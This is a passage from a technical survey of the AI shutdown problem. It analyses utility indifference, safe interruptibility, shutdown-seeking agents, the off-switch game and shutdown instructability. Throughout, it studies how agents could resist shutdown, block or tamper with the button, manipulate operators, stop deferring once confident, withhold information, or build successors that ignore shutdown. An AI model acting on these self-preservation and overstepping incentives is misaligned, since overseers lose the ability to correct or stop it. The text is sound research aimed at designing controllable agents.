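For the parcel robot, running on is worth 10. If $U_S$ is 1 when it stops after a press and 0 when it carries on, then $f = 10 - 1 = 9$. After a press, stopping is worth $1 + 9 = 10$ and carrying on is worth $0 + 9 = 9$, so the robot stops. Before the press, it expects 10 whether or not the press comes, so the probability of a press does not affect its calculations. If jamming the button lowers its utility by 0.01, the robot would expect 9.99 in both cases, so it leaves the button alone.

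Soares and colleagues prove in general for their three-step model that the agent will not give up any task utility to change the probability that someone presses the shutdown button. Until someone presses it, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues the task and is certain that nobody will press the button.

A fixed payment of 10 would not achieve this for long. If the robot gets a second conveyor belt and continuing to run becomes worth 20, it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. If the belt breaks and the value of continuing falls to 5, it has a reason to get itself switched off. So $f$ has to change with the value the agent expects from continuing to run, and in a longer task each history needs its own value of $f$.

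### How exact the payment has to be

The earlier limits on the gap between $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ determine how accurate the payment must be. If the robot can pay $c$ to raise or lower the probability of a press at the next step by $d$ (here a change in probability, not a cost), it gains by neither as long as

$$|V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}| \;\le\; \frac{c}{\gamma d}.$$

For $V_{\text{on}} = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.5$, the cost of interfering sets the following limits on the payment:

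| Cost $c$ | Payment must lie between | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9 and 11 | 10% |
| 0.045 | 9.9 and 10.1 | 1% |
| 0.0045 | 9.99 and 10.01 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 10 and 10 | none |

When interfering is free, the band closes to a point, and even a perfect payment leaves the robot indifferent between interfering and not interfering.

The more patient the agent, the narrower the band is relative to the payment. At $\gamma = 0.99$ continuing to run is worth 100, and with $c = 0.45$ the payment may be off by only 0.91, less than 1%. Thornley's theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* similarly show, for a wider class of agents, that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

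How hard this is to satisfy depends on whether the agent or a separate program calculates the payment. If the payment and the agent's decisions both use the agent's own estimate of $V_{\text{on}}$, any error in the estimate cancels out. That is why Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, insist on computing such corrections in the agent's model of the world, even when the model is wrong. If a separate program's estimate of $V_{\text{on}}$ is off by 2%, the payment is off by 0.2, which is too much when interfering reduces the agent's reward by only 0.045.

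### What an indifferent agent neglects

The correction removes the agent's reason to attack the button, but also any reason to maintain it. If a wire comes loose and fixing it would take sorting time worth 0.01 in reward, the robot leaves it loose.

The same problem arises when the agent builds successors. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that software which ignores the shutdown command is slightly quicker to write and raises $U_N$ from 10 to 10.01. If someone presses the button, though, the machines keep going and $U_S$ is $-1000$ instead of 0. The correction becomes $10.01 + 1000 = 1010.01$, so the pressed case is worth $-1000 + 1010.01 = 10.01$. The correction cancels the penalty, and the agent writes the dangerous software to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues regard this as hard to fix, because the method works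 by compensating the agent for whatever it loses when the button is pressed.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that small changes can determine whether an agent accepts or avoids shutdown. In CIRL, an agent infers its reward from a human's behaviour. In Carey's games, there is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function has a sign error, and in half of those cases the human loses 50 unless she can shut the AI down. The AI always obeys a shutdown command in a "button state", but it can take a route that avoids that state.

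- With a large fixed reward for shutdown, the AI shuts down even when its reward function is correct, and the human gets 0.
- With a payment equal to what the AI would have earned from the button state onwards, and a detour that costs it slightly, the AI passes through the button state. The human can shut down the faulty version and expects 0.9.
- With the same payment and a detour that earns slightly more, the AI avoids the button. The faulty cases alone then cost the human 2.5 on average, and the game has a negative value for her whatever she does.

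Carey thinks the profitable detour is just as realistic, because an AI might find another use for the button's hardware. Such a detour makes $c$ negative in the tolerance band. If scrapping the button earns the robot 0.045 and lowers the probability of a press by 0.5, a payment of 10 no longer protects the button. The payment must be at least 10.1, and at any higher payment the robot gains by causing a press if doing so loses it 0.045 or less.

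Giving the AI the reward it would have received by avoiding the button altogether would remove the reason for the detour, but the AI would always be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative. If the human broke these ties, as Carey considers, the AI would defer to her in every button state, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

### Bets on the button

The correction also distorts the agent's choices about anything correlated with a button press. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 for tails as well. The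 agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

Calculating the payment after the coin has landed would prevent this particular trick, because tails would then be worth 0 whether or not the button is pressed. Armstrong's original definition compares only worlds with the same history. But if the arm never fails, no world has both tails and an unpressed button, and the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong warned about this case, which was one reason he preferred a quantum measurement.

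The corrected robot also accepts bad bets. Suppose a bet gains it 0.1 if nobody presses the button and loses it 5 if somebody does. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the bet loses 2.45 on average, but the robot accepts it because $f$ makes up the loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief and present it as a useful tool for making an agent ignore an event. For example, an agent whose reward is the same constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is certain of tails. When the event is the agent's own shutdown, the agent also makes no preparations for stopping safely.

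A further weakness is that the payment depends on estimates. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a version that adds an offset to the shutdown utility. The offset is the most the agent could expect from the task minus the most it could expect from shutdown. The entry now describes this version as flawed, citing an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who were among the co-authors of "Corrigibility". The problem is that the offset contains the shutdown utility with a minus sign. The danger is clear if the robot can tamper with the estimates. If it makes the forecast for continuing to run read 15 when the true figure is 10, shutdown gives it 15, and making a press 50 percentage points likelier gains it $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 5 = 2.25$. A consistent Bayesian would gain nothing by merely ignoring bad news, because its average future forecast equals its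 present one, so it would have to corrupt the forecast itself.

### Repairs and the conditions they need

Several of these failures arise because the correction conditions on whether a press happens. *Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, asks instead what would happen if someone set the button by hand. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R_N \mid \text{do(no press)}] + \mathbb{E}[R_S \mid \text{do(press)}],$$

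where "do" means that an outside intervention fixes the button, whatever the agent has done to influence it, and $R_N$ and $R_S$ play the parts of $U_N$ and $U_S$. In the coin example, holding the button unpressed by hand leaves the coin fair, so the arm gains nothing. On the building site, the pressed case counts in full, and the dangerous software scores $10.01 - 1000$ against 10 for the safe kind.

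Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out when each method succeeds. They prove that utility indifference yields an agent that obeys every shutdown request that actually occurs, provided that:

1. the human still asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her in expectation;
2. the agent can still obey, whatever it did earlier in pursuit of the task;
3. both a press and no press always have some probability;
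4. shutting the agent down never leaves her worse off than a neutral baseline.

Causal indifference drops the requirement that both instructions be possible and requires only that some obedient policy exists. The agent then also obeys requests it did not expect. But the method still assumes that the human asks for shutdown when she should, and neither method makes the agent protect her judgement.

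Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent gets a little extra reward for manipulating its operator. She wants it to shut down half the time, but if it has manipulated her, she may fail to ask. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her and then obey her. Her expected utility is $-1/4$, whereas shutting the agent down at the start would have given her 0. Indifference removes the agent's motive to influence the button, but the agent may still have other reasons to take actions that influence it.

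Armstrong and O'Rourke try making the reward depend on an event the agent can't influence. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it soon gives everyone a wristband. If the reward for serving a drink instead depends on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID, the robot gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults. For shutdown, the reward would depend on whether the operator would have pressed the button under some default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this doesn't suit cases where people want actual control, because what they really do no longer determines the reward.

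### Changing the learning rule

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, ask which algorithms' learning is unaffected by interruptions, rather than editing the reward. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, the operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot can learn to stay indoors even though its designer wanted the boxes brought in.

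Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still, with probability $\theta$. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, there is a schedule of $\theta$ rising to 1 under which its learned behaviour converges to what would be optimal if it were never interrupted again.

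Whether this holds depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates of $Q(s,a)$ and after each step move the relevant entry towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning's update target uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whereas Sarsa's uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there. Suppose the best action is worth 10, an interruption forces the agent to take one worth 2, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Q-learning's target is $r + 9$ with or without the interruption. Sarsa's target falls to $r + 1.8$, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid states where people interrupt it.

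Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite MDP where every state can be reached from every other, given bounded rewards, standard learning rates and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. $\theta$ starts below 1 so that the agent can keep exploring. If someone stopped a robot every time it went outside, it would never learn what going outside is worth. Under one suitable schedule, the agent explores with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, and $\theta$ is set to $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. Standard Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a simple modification makes it so. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the analysis to several agents that learn at once.

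These results address only part of the shutdown problem. The theorem for Q-learning assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which a permanent off state violates, so it covers only pauses. It also describes only what the agent learns in the limit. As with utility indifference, an agent that has learned to disregard interruptions has no incentive to repair the shutdown button, even though it has no incentive to jam it.

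### Agents that want to be switched off

If the payment is well above $V_{\text{on}}$, small errors no longer give the agent a reason to block shutdown, because it wants to be off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building such agents on purpose, with shutdown as their only final goal. To get useful work from an agent like this, people would put obstacles between it and its off switch, then remove them once it had done its tasks.

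The obstacles can also serve as tripwires. If developers worry about hacking, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code, so that an AI that learns to break codes uses the skill to switch itself off. Martin and colleagues had suggested a similar design, an agent with negative rewards that destroys itself once it is competent enough, though they warned that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous.

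Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to specify as a goal than human flourishing, and easier to train than the exact balance that utility indifference requires. The goal also has a natural end. An AI that has to make a thousand paperclips can keep using more resources to check that it made them, but an AI that has shut down can't check anything. They concede that training could produce an agent that values pressing the button rather than being off, which would then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An agent might also resist attempts to change its goal, in which case it would not be corrigible in the broad sense.

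The assistants that a shutdown-seeking AI might build are a harder problem than "Shutdown-Seeking AI" allows. According to the paper, such an AI would make its assistants shutdown-seeking too, for the same safety reasons that people have. But people care what their machines do later, while an agent whose only goal is its own shutdown has no stake in what its assistants do once it is off.

The main objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent will misbehave to get itself switched off. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the parcel robot when it happens, and nothing else has any value to it. Its operator switches it off when it finishes its quota, which takes 20 steps, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ finishing the quota is worth $0.9^{20} \times 10 \approx 1.2$. If throwing parcels at people gets it switched off in two steps, throwing them is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. The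 robot would do better by finishing its quota only if the operator let it keep throwing parcels for more than 20 steps before switching it off.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can learn from such bad behaviour where the obstacles need work, and that an agent which only wants to be off fails in a relatively safe way. They suggest a "slow shutdown", which cuts a misbehaving agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing, without yet turning it off. Developers could then stop the harm without granting the reward. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test a development process and giving deployed systems other goals, though those systems would then lack the tripwire.

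A slow shutdown is effective against the parcel robot if the operator can reduce its power at once and is willing to wait before switching it off. The reduced-power state must not itself count as shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson also propose defining shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and designers who use that definition need to take care that reduced power doesn't meet it. The operator also has to keep to the delay, because if an agent can do so much damage that her best choice is to destroy it immediately, it gains by doing that damage.

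## Uncertainty about the reward: the off-switch game

An operator usually has a reason for switching a robot off, but a robot given compensating reward for shutdown receives the same amount whether she pressed the button because it was about to crush someone or leaned on it by accident. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the robot the goal of maximising the operator's utility, without telling it exactly what that utility is. If she reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to lower her utility, so the robot can gain by leaving the switch working.

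### Act, wait or switch off

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. Both then receive $U$.
- It can tell her the plan and wait. If she approves, both receive $U$. If she switches the robot off, both receive 0.
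- It can switch itself off. Both then receive 0.

Suppose she is rational, in the sense that she approves exactly when $U \ge 0$. Waiting then yields $\max(U, 0)$. Acting yields $U$ and switching off yields 0, and neither is ever larger than $\max(U,0)$. Waiting is therefore at least as good for every possible $U$, and so it is at least as good on average. The margin is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) = \min(G, L),$$

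where $G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ is the expected benefit, counting harmful cases as 0, and $L = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$ is the expected harm, counting beneficial cases as 0. If the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way, both numbers are positive and it strictly prefers to wait. Unlike a shutdown-seeking agent, it also has no reason to switch itself off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking is worth anything from $-40$ to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. If Rob instead believes the value lies between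 $-10$ and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. He still asks, but he would book without asking if the question took up more than 0.5 worth of Alice's time.

The argument depends on the human's decision being connected to $U$. If lightning switched the robot off with probability $q$, regardless of the plan's value, waiting would yield $(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain that uncertainty about the reward makes no difference in an ordinary MDP, because an agent that can never learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible functions were the true one. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its reward from the human's decision.

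### A human who makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good plans and approve bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human approves a plan worth $U$. The robot waits as long as

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[(1-\pi(U))\,U] \le 0.$$

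On average, the plans the human would approve must be good and those she would stop must be bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any belief and any pattern of human error.

A common model of error is $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means noisier choices. At $\beta = 0.5$ she lets through a plan worth $-1$ about 12% of the time and a plan worth $-3$ about 0.25% of the time, so she mostly errs when little is at stake. For this model, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which the robot stops waiting. If its belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it waits if and only if

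$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The proof is short. Take $\mu \ge 0$, so that the best alternative to waiting is acting. Then

$$\Delta = -\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{U}{1+e^{U/\beta}}\right] = -\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-U/2\beta}\cdot\frac{U}{e^{U/2\beta}+e^{-U/2\beta}}\right].$$

Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{-U/2\beta}$ gives, up to a positive constant, a Gaussian with the same variance and a lower mean, $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. The remaining fraction is an odd function of $U$ that is positive when $U > 0$, so its average has the same sign as the new mean. Waiting is therefore strictly better than acting when $\mu < \sigma^2/2\beta$ and strictly worse when $\mu > \sigma^2/2\beta$. By symmetry, the same bound applies to $|\mu|$ when $\mu$ is negative and the alternative is switching off.

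At $\beta = 0.5$ the bound equals $\sigma^2$. A robot with $\sigma = 1$ waits when its estimate of the plan's value is between $-1$ and 1, while a robot with $\sigma = 0.5$ waits only when its estimate is between $-0.25$ and 0.25. If both estimate the value at 0.6, the first robot waits and the second acts without waiting.

Little learning separates the two. If the robot starts at $\sigma = 1$ and makes independent observations of $U$, each with error of standard deviation 1, then after $n$ observations $\sigma^2 = 1/(1+n)$. Three observations lower the bound to 0.25, and 99 lower it to 0.01. Meanwhile, the robot's estimate settles near the true value. Unless that value is exactly 0, the robot eventually stops waiting and goes ahead if the plan is good or switches itself off if it is bad.

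Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the robot's beliefs are accurate, ignoring the switch does the human no harm by her own standard, because by then her mistakes would do her more harm than her corrections would prevent. But a robot that confidently holds false beliefs behaves the same way. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise find that when the human is imperfectly rational, waiting is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of her utility.

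Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that trusts both its goal and its competence has the usual incentive to weaken human control when the drawbacks are small enough. An agent that is sure what people want but unsure of its own plans can still benefit from correction.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human gained most when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the value of its work by making it worse at picking which plan to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more plans to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the game is limited because the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about $U$. With other sources, the robot might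 disable the switch, learn about $U$ another way, and then decide for itself whether to act.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The proof that the robot never loses by waiting uses the robot's own probabilities, so it gives the human no guarantee if those are wrong. Carey's games, in which an AI has a 10% chance of a sign error, also test this point before any payment for shutdown is added. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only she knows its value. A safe action is worth 1. With the sign error, the AI computes the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

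The faulty AI is properly uncertain about $\theta$, but it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. When she then orders a shutdown, the order can change the AI's beliefs about $\theta$, but no value of $\theta$ would make shutting down look better than carrying on, so the AI ignores her even when $\theta = 1$. Uncertainty leads to deference only if the AI considers a possibility in which the human is right.

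Carey's broader objection is that an off switch is meant for cases where everything else has failed. If it works only when the programmers have got the prior and the reward model right, it fails when they most need it. He prefers a guarantee that depends on one small, verified piece of code. Hard-coded obedience does make the agent shut down in this game, as long as the agent cannot bypass the button.

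Smaller errors matter too. In the Gaussian case with $\mu = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the robot waits only if $\sigma$ is at least $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77. If the evidence warrants $\sigma = 1$, a designer who sets it more than about 23% too low removes the robot's incentive to wait.

Neth obtains a similar result by letting Alice's answers mislead. With probability $\epsilon$ she says no to a booking she would like, or yes to one she wouldn't, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Waiting is then worth $(1-\epsilon)G - \epsilon L$, and acting is worth $G - L$. When acting is the better alternative, Rob waits only if

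$$\epsilon \le \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The confident Rob has $G = 40.5$ and $L = 0.5$, so he stops deferring once about 1.2% of answers are misleading. The less confident Rob has $G = 18$ and $L = 8$, and he tolerates an error rate of almost 31%. The tolerance depends on how much harm Rob thinks he might do, so an agent that is nearly sure it can do no harm will override even a very reliable human.

Confident Rob still wants to hear Alice's answer, provided he doesn't have to obey it. At $\epsilon = 2\%$, deferring to her is worth 39.68 and booking outright is worth 40. If he could listen first and then decide, he would book even if she said no, because the booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average. An agent can therefore have an incentive to learn what people want without having an incentive to let them decide.

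Neth argues that if designers built Rob to assume that people never mislead, its poor model of people would make it do badly at many useful tasks. His main complaint is that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but they now have to specify the right prior over human preferences, which is presumably just as hard. The two hotel cases suggest that this complaint is slightly overstated. A broad prior can be wrong in many details and still leave a wide margin, while a fixed reward function leaves no margin of this kind. However, the prior narrows once Rob starts learning.

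Neth also questions whether an AI would value information at all. The result for a rational human resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good assumed an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some theories of rational choice allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or to use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, and such agents sometimes refuse free information. Even an expected-utility maximiser may refuse it if it suspects that it will update wrongly, and no machine can be certain of updating correctly, because exact Bayesian updating is in general too hard to compute.

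These attitudes matter less in the original game than Neth suggests. If Alice's answer is always right and takes effect automatically, waiting does at least as well as acting for every possible value of $U$, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to avoid waiting. These attitudes become a problem when her answers can mislead or when Rob has to interpret them himself.

### When each side knows something different

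So far, the human has known exactly what the plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI still want the same thing, and the human is still rational, but each observes only part of the situation.

In one of their examples, an AI has some code that deletes files on the human's computer. The code is of type A or type B, and only the AI knows which. Her operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs, while not running it pays 0:

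| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the AI to ask every time. She refuses with version 1, because the four possible payoffs average $-0.75$, and agrees with version 2, so the expected payoff is $(3+3)/6 = 1$.

Now suppose she can see the full number. If the AI asks every time, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, for an expected payoff of $7/6$. They do better if the AI runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. She can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, so she refuses only on 1.0, where running it would have a payoff of $-5$. The expected payoff of this plan is $(1-2+3+3+3)/6 = 4/3$. The human has more information than before, and the AI asks less often. With the old information, the same plan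 would have had an expected payoff of only $5/6$, because she could not have told 1.0 from 1.1.

If the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't know, it loses nothing by always deferring to the human. If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues prove that between these extremes, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less.

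An AI that can tell the human everything it has observed loses nothing by always waiting. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can turn an AI that always waits into one that almost never does. Similar examples exist even when the human ignores what the AI's questions imply. Giving such a human more information can also lower the payoff, which gives the AI a reason to withhold it.

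In all these examples, bypassing the switch raises the payoff that the human and the AI share, so it is harmless if that payoff captures everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not, since many preferences don't fit into a payoff function. They also leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Nayebi later uses a multi-step version of their game to study agents that rank obedience above the task.

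### Several agents under one overseer

Agrawal and colleagues study two agents that answer to the same person. They call an agent corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching itself off, a narrower definition than usual.

If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, the case for deference still holds. Whatever the second agent does adds the same expected amount to each of the first agent's three options, so it doesn't affect which option is best. The same holds for any number of agents.

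It can fail when the actions interact. Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager with $\beta = 1$ can stop either campaign if its agent waits for her. The first campaign is worth $u_1$ if it runs alone, and the second is worth $u_2$. If both run, they split the budget and their combined value is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent believes that its own campaign has mean value 0.48 and the other's has mean value $-0.48$, each with standard deviation 1. Since 0.48 is below the single-agent bound of $1/2$, each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

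Together, however, the agents have only one stable outcome in which neither randomises, and in it both launch without asking. If agent 2 has already launched, the manager can choose only between running both campaigns and running agent 2's alone, and agent 1 expects agent 2's campaign to be harmful on its own. Launching is then worth $-0.10$ to agent 1, and waiting is worth $-0.18$. Agent 2 reasons in the same way. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited, receiving 0.39 and 0.40 instead of $-0.10$ and 0.10.

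Agrawal and colleagues show that when the other agent has acted, the single-agent test still applies, but to the difference an agent's own action makes. For agent 1 this difference is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2 - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$. Its variance is 0.32, which gives a bound of 0.16. Its mean is 0.384, which is above the bound, so agent 1 doesn't wait. If the two means were $m$ and $-m$ instead of 0.48 and $-0.48$, each agent alone would wait up to $m = 0.5$, but both launching would be a stable outcome once $m$ exceeded 0.3, which testing each agent separately would miss.

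### Repeated play

An assistant that works for years must decide many times whether to act or ask a human first. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game with many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

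Their main theorem gives two conditions under which an agent that benefits from no longer asking the human in some state doesn't make her worse off by stopping. First, each player's value must split into a part that both share and a part that the player's own policy can't affect, so anything the agent gains by acting alone must come from the shared part. Second, the human's separate part must not fall when the agent stops asking, so she can't benefit from the questions for their own sake.

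The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then the theorem is obvious. It is more informative when the rewards nearly match. Suppose each player's reward differs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step. If the agent stops asking because it gains by doing so, the human loses at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 4 arises because each player's value can differ from the common value by $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, and the comparison involves two players and two policies. For $\kappa = 0.01$, the bound is 0.4 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 4 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a small mismatch can lead to a large loss over a long future.

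Overman and Bayati tested the shared reward on a grid where a trained agent's usual route ran through newly added lava. The reward penalised unsafe moves heavily, and asking and overseeing slightly. A simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. With training, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to none, and the rate at which the two players intervened fell from about half the time to 28%. In a second experiment, language models played both roles in simulated office and household tasks.

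Unlike in the original game, the agent here defers because oversight prevents moves that the reward penalises, so it can go on asking after it has learned everything about the reward. But the designer has to list the unsafe moves, and the agent has no reason to ask about a danger that the list omits.

### What the human is guaranteed

These games test whether the agent wants to wait. Carey and Everitt start from what the human needs and define a property of behaviour, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

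- Obedience: the agent, along with any subagents, would shut down whenever she asked, even in situations where she in fact doesn't ask.
- Vigilance: she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her than stopping it. The agent's behaviour must ensure that she does.
- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves her, in expectation, no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

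An agent with all three properties gives her an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, she asks the agent to stop and it does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. She therefore does at least as well as if she had always shut the agent down, and caution ensures that always shutting it down has an expected utility of at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by arranging for a disaster to follow its shutdown. She might then be right never to ask it to stop, and still be worse off than if she had never built it.

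Carey and Everitt contrast this with an agent that shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she says, because the manipulation has reversed her instructions. The chatbot stops at the right times, but if her values changed and she simply wanted it to obey her, her utility would be $-1$, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

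They prove that an agent has both obedience and vigilance if and only if the human does at least as well with it as by shutting it down, under every change in her values and requests that leaves her vigilance intact. An agent that has learned only her present values, even perfectly, can fail this test.

The definition allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also talk her into giving it more computing power, as long as she was better off overall. An agent that meets the definition is also difficult to build. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a task reward subject to all three conditions, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. If designers could specify that utility, they could have the agent maximise it directly and would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the two conditions, for example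 by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her or by penalising actions that are hard to reverse. However, the theorem requires her to be vigilant with probability one, and they expect that some existing methods won't achieve this.

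## Preferences only between lives of equal length

Carey and Everitt's guarantee depends on a human who asks for shutdown at the right moments. The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a condition on the agent alone that would stop it from resisting shutdown even if its goals turned out badly. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he proves three theorems, each from its own list of harmless-looking conditions. Together, the theorems suggest that a useful agent that meets these conditions will often interfere with its shutdown button. A designer who wants to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone must therefore be sure that the agent breaks at least one of the conditions.

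The theorems describe an agent that has finished training, so they concern its preferences rather than a reward function. The agent ranks trajectories, which are possible lives, each a complete sequence of states and actions. It also ranks lotteries, which give each trajectory a probability according to the agent's beliefs.

### Why the agent prevents the press

The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Say it puts the chance of a press at 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. A press shuts it down at once, and the three actions have no other effect on what happens later. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

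- *Option Set Independence*: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what else happens.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
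- *Transitivity*: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Now suppose that it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed.

1. It looks a step ahead, so it treats each action as a lottery between a pressed and an unpressed outcome.
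2. The unpressed outcome after trying to prevent a press differs from the unpressed outcome after leaving the button alone only in the attempt itself. The agent doesn't care about attempts, so it can treat these as a single outcome. The same goes for the pressed outcomes.
3. Only the chances remain. Preventing gives the agent a 90% chance of the outcome it prefers, leaving the button alone gives 50%, and causing a press gives 10%. By Better Chances, preventing ranks highest.
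4. Transitivity carries this ranking over to the original lotteries, and Option Set Independence makes it hold with all three actions on offer.

The agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one, so it tries to prevent the press every time. If it prefers the pressed outcome, then by the same argument it causes a press. The result matches the blocking inequality with a cost of zero, but it covers agents that don't maximise expected reward.

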